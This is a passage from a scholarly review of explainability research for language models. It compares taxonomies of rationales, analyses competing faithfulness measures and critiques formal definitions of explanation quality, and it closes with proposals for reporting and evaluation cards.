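Kotonya and Toni sort explanations by how much structure they have. They would call the highlight "free-form", a class that includes both highlighted words and written text. Wiegreffe and Marasović list "free-form" as a synonym for free-text explanations, which they contrast with highlights. The two papers also classify whole datasets differently. Wiegreffe and Marasović list the evidence in SciFact and in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, as highlights. Kotonya and Toni give SciFact as an example of argumentative explanation and HotpotQA as an example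 of deductive explanation.

Most of these differences are not contradictions, because the same explanations can be sorted by different properties, just as a library can sort the same books by size or by subject. An explanation can take the form of a highlight and also come from an analysis of attention. Lyu and colleagues trace much of the confusion to schemes that do not state which property they sort by. Some lists put "example-based", "local" and "global" side by side, although the first concerns what an explanation consists of and the others concern how much of the model's behaviour it covers. The term "saliency method" only means that the output is a set of importance scores for input features, so each of Lyu and colleagues' five families contains methods that fit the name.

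A classification does more harm when including an explanation in a category implies that it has passed a test. Mendez Guzman and colleagues say extractive rationalization aims to find the parts of the input that the prediction relies on most. They include attention weights, which suggests that these weights show what the prediction relies on. Lyu and colleagues call that claim questionable. Better labels would not settle this disagreement, because it is about evidence and definitions.

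### The story people read into an explanation

Even if researchers used the same words, cited them accurately and sorted explanations in the same way, they could still disagree about whether highlighting sentence A faithfully explains the film-review prediction. In their 2021 paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a reason for this when they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete", as Shanklin and colleagues recount. They proposed to complete it with the causal story that people read into an explanation, so that an explanation is faithful if that story is true of the model.

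When the 2016 model gave a beer's colour as its rationale in the beer reviews, the encoder did rely on those words, but a reader will suppose that the model treated the colour as something the reviewer liked. If the colour was instead a code for "positive", the reader is wrong and the rationale fails Jacovi and Goldberg's test.

Their proposal works best when people agree on the story. If one reader takes the highlighted sentence A as something the model needed and another takes it as enough for the prediction, only the second is right, so the same highlight is faithful to the second reader's story but not to the first's. Shanklin and colleagues agree that faithfulness depends on what people take an explanation to claim, but they also ask what would justify attributing one claim to it rather than another.

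### Opposite rankings

Shanklin and colleagues start by defining when two measures of faithfulness disagree. They call the measures rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model output, the measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The definition ignores differences in scale.

They prove with one example that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, are all rank-non-equivalent to one another. A model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation assigns a weight to every feature, and its rationale consists of the two features with the highest weights. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each weight and the actual fall in the score when that feature is removed. Three explanations then get these results:

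| Weights of features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so they are a poor sufficient rationale. Features 2 and 3 alone give 7, the best of the three. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves only 1 and 2, which lowers the score by 19, so the third explanation scores best on comprehensiveness.

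In the film review, A and B changed places because sentence C, the complaint about the ending, counted against the prediction. In this example, adding a feature never lowers the score, so measures can disagree even when no evidence counts against the prediction. The proof shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with real models.

### Three components, eight criteria

To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write measures of faithfulness in one general form:

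faithfulness = 𝒜 [ ℓ(s(x), s(x′)) ], with x′ drawn from ν

Here s(x) is the model's score for the original input and s(x′) its score for an altered one. The formula has three components that a researcher must choose:

- *Comparisons* (ν): which altered inputs to test.
- *Assessment* (ℓ): which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- *Aggregation* (𝒜): how to combine the assessments into one number.

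Comprehensiveness for sentence A compares the full review with the review without A. The assessment is the fall in probability, which is also the average because there is only one comparison. Sufficiency uses A alone as the comparison, and its assessment is the fall in probability with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.

The form has restrictions. A researcher may not use the model's scores to pick the comparisons, and the assessment may use only the scores for the original and altered inputs. The explanation has to affect the comparisons, the assessment or both. A rewritten measure must also rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original measure does. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing criteria meet these conditions:

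| Criterion | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | the weights predict the change in score | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of features replaced | larger total weights go with larger falls | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | the score falls | mean |
| Area over the perturbation curve | growing sets of top-ranked features disturbed | the score falls | mean |
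| Prediction gap on important features | noise added to top-ranked features | the score changes in either direction | mean |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | the score stays high | mean |
| Insertion | top-ranked features restored step by step | the score is high | mean |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | noise added to all other features | the score hardly changes | mean |

The first two test whether the weights match the changes in the score. The next three test whether the prediction depends on the selected features, and the last three test whether those features are enough to support it.

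The measures in the table differ in small but important ways. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve have the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons. The prediction gap on important features ignores the direction of a change. If a researcher applied that rule to deletions in the film review, sentence C would get a positive score because removing it raises the probability, whereas comprehensiveness gives C a negative score for the same change. Later papers that change the percentages in the ERASER scores use different comparisons but keep the old name.

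### What a rationale claims

Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for this variety. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do with fairness and privacy. They might share one idea and make it precise in different ways, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for different ways of making a shared idea precise. All eight criteria compare an explanation's claim with the model's scores, so their differences don't come from different standards of accuracy. They can't come from measurement error either, because the rewritten criteria reproduce the originals exactly and still define different quantities.

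Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival ideas is weaker than it looks. They chose their eight criteria to fit a general form that restricts an assessment to the model's scores, so the criteria cannot show that the whole field shares one idea. They mention one rival view, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, but no test based on that view could appear in their table. They also leave out tests that change the model, such as the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues.

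They have a second argument that does not depend on the table. Only a definite claim can be tested for accuracy, and a rationale does not specify which claim it makes, as the two readings of sentence A show. A list of weights can likewise be read as a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the features, or just a selection of the top few. The instruction "be accurate" does not settle which of these claims a researcher should test. This argument is convincing, and it explains why better measurement of the film review could not show which definition was right.

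### Reasons for refusing a loan

A practical setting may supply what the instruction leaves out. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. The procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile the lender would approve, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

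The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and the law is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. Both considerations favour comparing the applicant with a reference close to the approval threshold. An example in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile.

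The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. The procedure divides the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

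Ranking factors by what each would change alone does not work in every case. If the penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would get any credit. The same redundancy made A and B individually dispensable in the film review. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and leave the assessment and aggregation components of this case to future work.

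### A defect or a choice?

Many researchers treat the variety as a defect. Clinciu and Hastie expected standard terms to become more important as regulators began to require explanations. Lyu and colleagues complain that researchers define faithfulness ad hoc through whichever test they use, which produces incompatible results and makes progress hard to judge. Kotonya and Toni respond with their own formal definitions. Shanklin and colleagues quote two recent conclusions that are more pessimistic, one that some measures are not reliable enough for real use and another that faithfulness may not be a sensible goal for certain networks. They themselves think people should expect several measures and justify which one they choose for each use.

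Both diagnoses are partly right, because they fit different problems. Nobody benefits when "encoder" names opposite networks or when two papers compute "sufficiency" differently, and researchers can fix these defects without agreeing on a theory of explanation. But "the prediction depends on this" and "this is enough for the prediction" are different claims that can both be true and useful, so a single official definition would make one of them harder to express.

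Justifying each choice separately has drawbacks. A benchmark has no single user whose purpose could decide between measures, and researchers still need common tests to compare their methods. Companies could also misuse the freedom to choose. Shanklin and colleagues cite legal research warning that ambiguity lets companies pick explanations that are difficult to contest. They answer that people should report their choices and their reasons, so that others can challenge both. That would help, but in the loan example people would still disagree about the hardest choice after it was reported.

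Their conclusions also cover only feature weights and selected rationales, though they suggest that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactual explanations. A contrastive edit already has one definite meaning, which is that the model gives another label after this change. A free-text rationale can be explicit about what it means, but many are not. For example, "The review is positive because the plot is gripping" is as ambiguous as highlighting sentence A.

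## Would formal definitions make explanations comparable?

Formal definitions might help if researchers disagree because their terms are loose. Kotonya and Toni propose such definitions for fact verification and expect them to work for other tasks. They sort explanations by structure, state properties that each kind should have, and turn some of those properties into scores.

Few papers on explanation formally define what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% gave such a definition. The figures are rough because the language model's answers matched the researchers' in 22 of the 25 cases they checked by hand.

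### Three classes of explanation

The simplest class, a free-form explanation, is a sequence of propositions. Kotonya and Toni don't restrict what counts as a proposition, so it may be a full statement, a phrase or a single word. To explain a particular prediction, the sequence must include some part of the input and the prediction itself, although the prediction may be implicit. Their example is a fact-check of the claim that a popular Facebook post about the mathematician Alan Turing is truthful. The verdict is "mostly true", and the explanation is that the post got most of the facts right, there is no evidence Turing inspired the Apple logo, and his death deserves a closer look than the post gave it.

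A deductive explanation adds a relation that links pairs of propositions. In the example, a model has verified the claim that a daffodil can live for more than two years:

- p₁: Daffodils belong to the narcissus genus, whose plants are perennial.
- p₂: A perennial plant has a minimum life span of two years.
- p₃: A daffodil plant can live for more than two years.

The relation links p₁ to p₂, and p₂ to the claim, p₃. A link may mean that one proposition is a reason for the next, or only that the two have something in common. Only the looser meaning fits this example, because the fact that daffodils are perennial is no reason to think that perennials live for two years.

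An argumentative explanation consists of arguments, each with premises and a conclusion, and records which arguments support or attack each other. An argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts the other's premises or conclusion. It supports another if its conclusion implies one of the other's premises, or the other's conclusion. Kotonya and Toni's example refutes the claim that the King of the United States lives in the White House:

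- a₁: The United States is a republic and has no king, so no king of the country lives there.
- a₂: The White House is the President's official residence, so it can't be a king's.
- a₃: The head of a republic usually has the title "president", so the country's head of state is the President.

In one version of the explanation, a₃ supports a₂. In another, a₁ and a₂ also support each other, because they have the same conclusion. Neither version contains an attack, but attacks would let an explanation show the conflicting evidence behind an uncertain prediction.

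### Properties and scores

Kotonya and Toni define the following properties, among others:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Coherence | no group of propositions in the explanation is contradictory |
| Non-circularity | no chain of links leads from a proposition back to itself |
| Strong relevance | every proposition has a direct link to the prediction |
| Weak relevance | every proposition has a direct link or a chain of links to the prediction |
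| Non-redundancy | without any one of its propositions, the explanation no longer explains the prediction |
| Dialectical faithfulness | the strength of the arguments for and against the prediction matches the model's confidence |

Coherence applies to all three classes of explanation, the next four properties to deductive explanations, and dialectical faithfulness to argumentative ones. Under dialectical faithfulness, if the model has top confidence, no argument may contradict the conclusion of an argument for the prediction. If its confidence is high, the arguments for the prediction must be stronger than those attacking them. If its confidence is low, the explanation must contain either only weak arguments for the prediction or stronger arguments against it.

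For an explanation with N propositions, the scores are:

coherence = share of all subsets of the propositions that contradict neither the prediction nor the input

weak relevance = (propositions with a path to the prediction) / N

strong relevance = (propositions with a direct link to the prediction) / N

redundancy = 1 − (propositions that are in the input and connected to the rest) / N

The daffodil chain is non-circular and weakly relevant, but not strongly relevant, because p₁ reaches the claim only through p₂. Its strong relevance score is 1/3 because N counts the claim as well as the two premises. An explanation could get a perfect score only by linking the claim to itself, which non-circularity forbids. Kotonya and Toni presumably meant to count only the premises, which would give the chain 1/2 for strong relevance and 1 for weak relevance.

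### Is the daffodil chain redundant?

Kotonya and Toni's definition of non-redundancy wrongly makes the chain in their own example redundant. Suppose the input consists of the claim and the two facts. By their definition, a deductive explanation needs only the prediction and some part of the input. Removing p₁ leaves p₂, which is in the input, and p₃, which is the prediction, so what remains still counts as an explanation. The same is true if p₂ is removed instead. Any explanation with two or more premises is likewise redundant, because at least one premise can always be removed.

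The redundancy score gives the opposite result. If the claim counts as input, all three propositions are in the input and connected, so the score is 1 − 3/3 = 0, the best possible. If only the two facts count, the claim itself raises the score to 1/3, which Kotonya and Toni take to mean that the chain contains something superfluous.

The score would also miss real padding. If the evidence included "Daffodils are often yellow" and the explanation linked this to p₁, all four propositions would be in the input and connected, so the score would still be 0.

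Kotonya and Toni's summary in words shows that they intend that nobody should be able to drop a proposition and still justify the prediction. A repaired definition would therefore test whether the remaining propositions support the prediction, rather than whether they include the right ingredients. The chain is not redundant under that definition. Without p₂, nothing indicates how long perennials live, and without p₁, nothing indicates that daffodils are perennial. A matching score would be the share of premises that someone could drop individually, which is 0 out of 2 for the original chain and 1 out of 3 when the premise about yellow flowers is added. This requires a judgement about support, which has to be lenient even in the daffodil example, because living for at least two years does not strictly imply being able to live for more than two.

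### Coherent with what?

The coherence score has a similar problem. The definition requires that an explanation's propositions not contradict each other, but the score checks them against the prediction and the input instead. If someone added to the daffodil chain that daffodils flower every spring and that they never flower, the explanation would be incoherent, yet neither addition would conflict with the claim or the evidence. In classical logic, a contradictory pair implies every statement, including that the claim is false, but a person, or a model trained to recognise contradictions in ordinary text, probably wouldn't treat the pair as contradicting the claim.

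The reverse error occurs when an explanation refutes a claim. Treated as an explanation, a₁ from the White House example has two propositions, that the United States has no king and that no king of the country lives in the White House. If the input includes the refuted claim, each proposition contradicts it, and so do both together. Of the four subsets, only the empty one contradicts nothing, so a good explanation scores 1/4.

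An earlier paper by Kotonya and Toni, *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020), suggests how to repair the score. It separates local coherence, which forbids contradictions between sentences of the explanation, from global coherence, which concerns their fit with the claim. It also makes an exception for false claims, which a good explanation ought to contradict. The 2024 score resembles global coherence without this exception. A score that matches the 2024 definition would look only inside the explanation:

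local coherence = 1 − (contradictory subsets) / (all subsets)

This equals 1 exactly when the definition holds. The two statements about flowering would lower it to 0.75, because a quarter of all subsets contain both. Contradictions with the evidence or the verdict could have a separate score.

The second version of the White House explanation also breaks the framework's rule against cycles of support or attack, because a₁ and a₂ support each other. Kotonya and Toni note that support through a shared conclusion typically goes both ways, so the rule would exclude most explanations in which two arguments agree. It would make more sense to apply the rule only where one argument supplies another's premise, because a cycle there means that an argument depends on itself. The definition of acceptability also contains a slip. The property requires the arguments for a confident prediction to counter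 every attack on them, but the formal condition as printed requires that they *cannot*.

None of these errors is fatal, and they are a point in favour of formal definitions, because nobody could have checked a vaguer account closely enough to find them.

### What the properties leave out

A more serious limit is that the definitions use nothing from the model except its prediction and level of confidence. No property depends on how the model would respond to a different input. Kotonya and Toni chose to focus on the form of explanations and leave properties such as faithfulness and sufficiency to other work.

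Because of this choice, an explanation can meet these definitions and still be wrong about the model. For the review of the film about Iran, someone could explain the negative prediction by writing that the reviewer was disappointed, that disappointed reviewers dislike a film, and that the review is therefore negative. This explanation is coherent, non-circular, weakly relevant and, by the repaired definition, non-redundant, but it misreports the model, which relied on the word "Iran".

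Dialectical faithfulness would not expose the error. When a model has top confidence, an explanation can pass by leaving out every opposing argument, while a fuller explanation may fail. For the three-sentence film review, the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.90. An explanation that includes the slow ending as an argument for "negative" fails if 0.90 counts as top confidence, but it can pass if 0.90 counts as high confidence. Kotonya and Toni do not define the boundary between the two.

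A definition can be formal and still depend on the model's behavior. Bassan and colleagues formally define a sufficient reason as a part of the input that keeps the model's prediction the same when the other parts change. Two models that reach the same prediction in different ways can therefore have different sufficient reasons, whereas the same well-formed argument could pass Kotonya and Toni's tests for both.

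Kotonya and Toni report no experiments with the framework. They have released code for its metrics, *Evaluating Explanations* (2024), but there is little sign so far that others have adopted it. Their 2020 coherence measures have been used more, for example in *RU22Fact* (2024), a study of fact-checking about the Russia-Ukraine conflict.

Results with those older measures suggest that a formal property can be hard to test and may miss what people value. The strictest measure, strong global coherence, requires every sentence of an explanation to imply the claim. In the 2020 paper, people judged that 76.8% of a sample of published explanations met it, but the figure for the whole test set was between 1% and 9% according to three language-inference models. People were probably applying a looser standard, because the questionnaire asked about an explanation's relevance to the claim. The daffodil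 chain would fail the strict definition, because neither fact implies the claim by itself.

Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024), in *Tell Me Why*, applied the same measures to language models' explanations of health claims. They rebuilt the measures from the published description because Kotonya and Toni had not released that code. The automatic scores correlated only weakly with human judgements of quality. One false claim was that the Obama administration had closed the Amber Alert programme, which helps find missing children, because of a government shutdown. A Llama model, given the verdict and asked only to explain it, wrote just that the programme was not shut down during the government shutdown. This explanation is locally coherent because a single sentence has no other sentence to contradict, but it only restates the verdict. In this setting, 94% of the model's explanations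 avoided contradicting the claim, the best result of any model, but only 25% of those that people checked met all seven of the study's human criteria.

### Where other rationales fit

The framework can include snippets, sentence sets and contrastive edits, but it does not apply the tests that define them. For example, a snippet such as "gripping" counts as free-form and is automatically coherent, because it makes no statement that could contradict anything. The framework does not test whether "gripping" is enough for the model's prediction.

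A sentence set can become a deductive or an argumentative explanation, but someone must first add the relations between its sentences. SciFact's annotators, for example, marked which sentences belong together but not how they connect. Alternative sets are harder to represent. If a deductive explanation contains two sets that are each enough for the verdict, each makes the other redundant, even under the repaired definition. In an argumentative explanation, the two sets are separate arguments for the same verdict, so they support each other and break the rule against cycles.

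Contrastive edits lose the most under these definitions, which have no place for a second prediction on a different input. Kotonya and Toni suggest using attacks to represent the contrast between the prediction and its alternative. For the film review, one argument could run from a gripping plot to "positive" and another from a dull plot to "negative", and these would attack each other. But the two arguments would look the same whether or not the prediction actually changed when "dull" replaced "gripping", which is what the edit is meant to show.

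A formal definition can also describe human reasoning instead of a model. *Rationale Trees* (Tocchetti, Yang and Brambilla, 2023) formalises the steps by which people reason about a text. Each node of a rationale tree usually consists of two passages and a label for the relation between them, such as "support" in claim verification. The nodes below it link smaller parts of those passages. For the daffodil claim, the top node would link the evidence to the claim, and a lower node might link "a minimum life span of two years" to "more than two years". Kotonya and Toni's relevance scores would mean little here, because every node in a tree is connected to the top node by construction. Both formalisations are precise, but that doesn't make their explanations comparable.

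### Declaring what an explanation claims

A more modest remedy would leave the competing definitions in place and ask researchers to declare which one they are using. A short declaration could state an explanation's form, what it is a reason for, the test it must pass and its intended use. For the 2016 method of Lei and colleagues and for MiCE, it might look like this:

| | Lei and colleagues | MiCE |
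|---|---|---|
| Form | short phrases selected from the input | an edited copy of the input |
| Reason for | the gold rating in training, but the model's prediction by definition | an existing model's prediction, as opposed to one chosen alternative |
| Test | an encoder trained with the generator gives nearly the same rating from the phrases alone | the existing model gives the chosen alternative for the edited text, after a search for a small edit |
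| Intended use | letting someone check the basis of a prediction, for instance in medicine | answering "why this and not that?" and finding faults in a model |

Writing the declaration shows the mismatch between Lei and colleagues' definition and their training objective. It also shows why some comparisons are misleading. The accuracy of Lei and colleagues' encoder and the flip rate of MiCE are both success rates, but they measure success at different tasks, so the method with the higher rate isn't necessarily better.

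Methods that declare the same test may still need to give more detail before their explanations can be compared. Two papers that both report sufficiency, for example, would also have to state their comparisons, assessment and aggregation, the three components that Shanklin and colleagues distinguish.

Recent proposals for reporting standards cover parts of such a declaration. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that divide a prediction among input features. The checklist starts with the exact output to be explained, the definition of a feature and the baseline for comparison. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) records which types of explanation a system offers, while *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) puts a method's description and test results on one card.

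*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) addresses the problem of competing definitions more directly by separating an explanation's claim from the method used to verify it. It accepts any method that the intended audience considers adequate. This suits a field in which explanations serve many purposes, but an undemanding audience could approve a weak test.

The most detailed template is for metrics rather than explanations. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys and found that papers often introduce a metric without stating which property it measures. On their card, researchers state that property, the metric's assumptions and known failures, and how a method could score well without giving better explanations. If two metrics give conflicting results, researchers must also state which property matters more for the intended use.

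The paper's worked example is a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked features step by step and measures the area under the model's confidence curve. According to the completed card, a method could exploit the test by choosing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural. The card recommends this test over one that restores features when users need to know which features are necessary for the model's prediction.

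The example also shows that the template has no field for a metric's formula or for whether higher or lower scores are better. When confidence falls quickly, the area under the curve is small, so a low score should indicate a good explanation, but the completed card presents a high score as good. With either field, someone might have caught the mistake.

Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that their card can't settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. A declaration with vague terms has the same weakness. Formal definitions are most useful here because they could tie the word "sufficient" in a declaration to one exact condition on the model's behaviour.

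Researchers may also ignore a form that nobody requires. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest introducing their card at workshops first and adding it to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use. People who use explanation methods need something like it in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods, and 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

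Some would object that it is too early to standardise, because successful methods in deep learning came before the theory and agreement on explanations might emerge in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in predictive performance, which explanation research lacks. This is a stronger argument for asking researchers to state their tests than for imposing one definition, because they can measure progress on a stated test while disagreeing about whether it is the right one.
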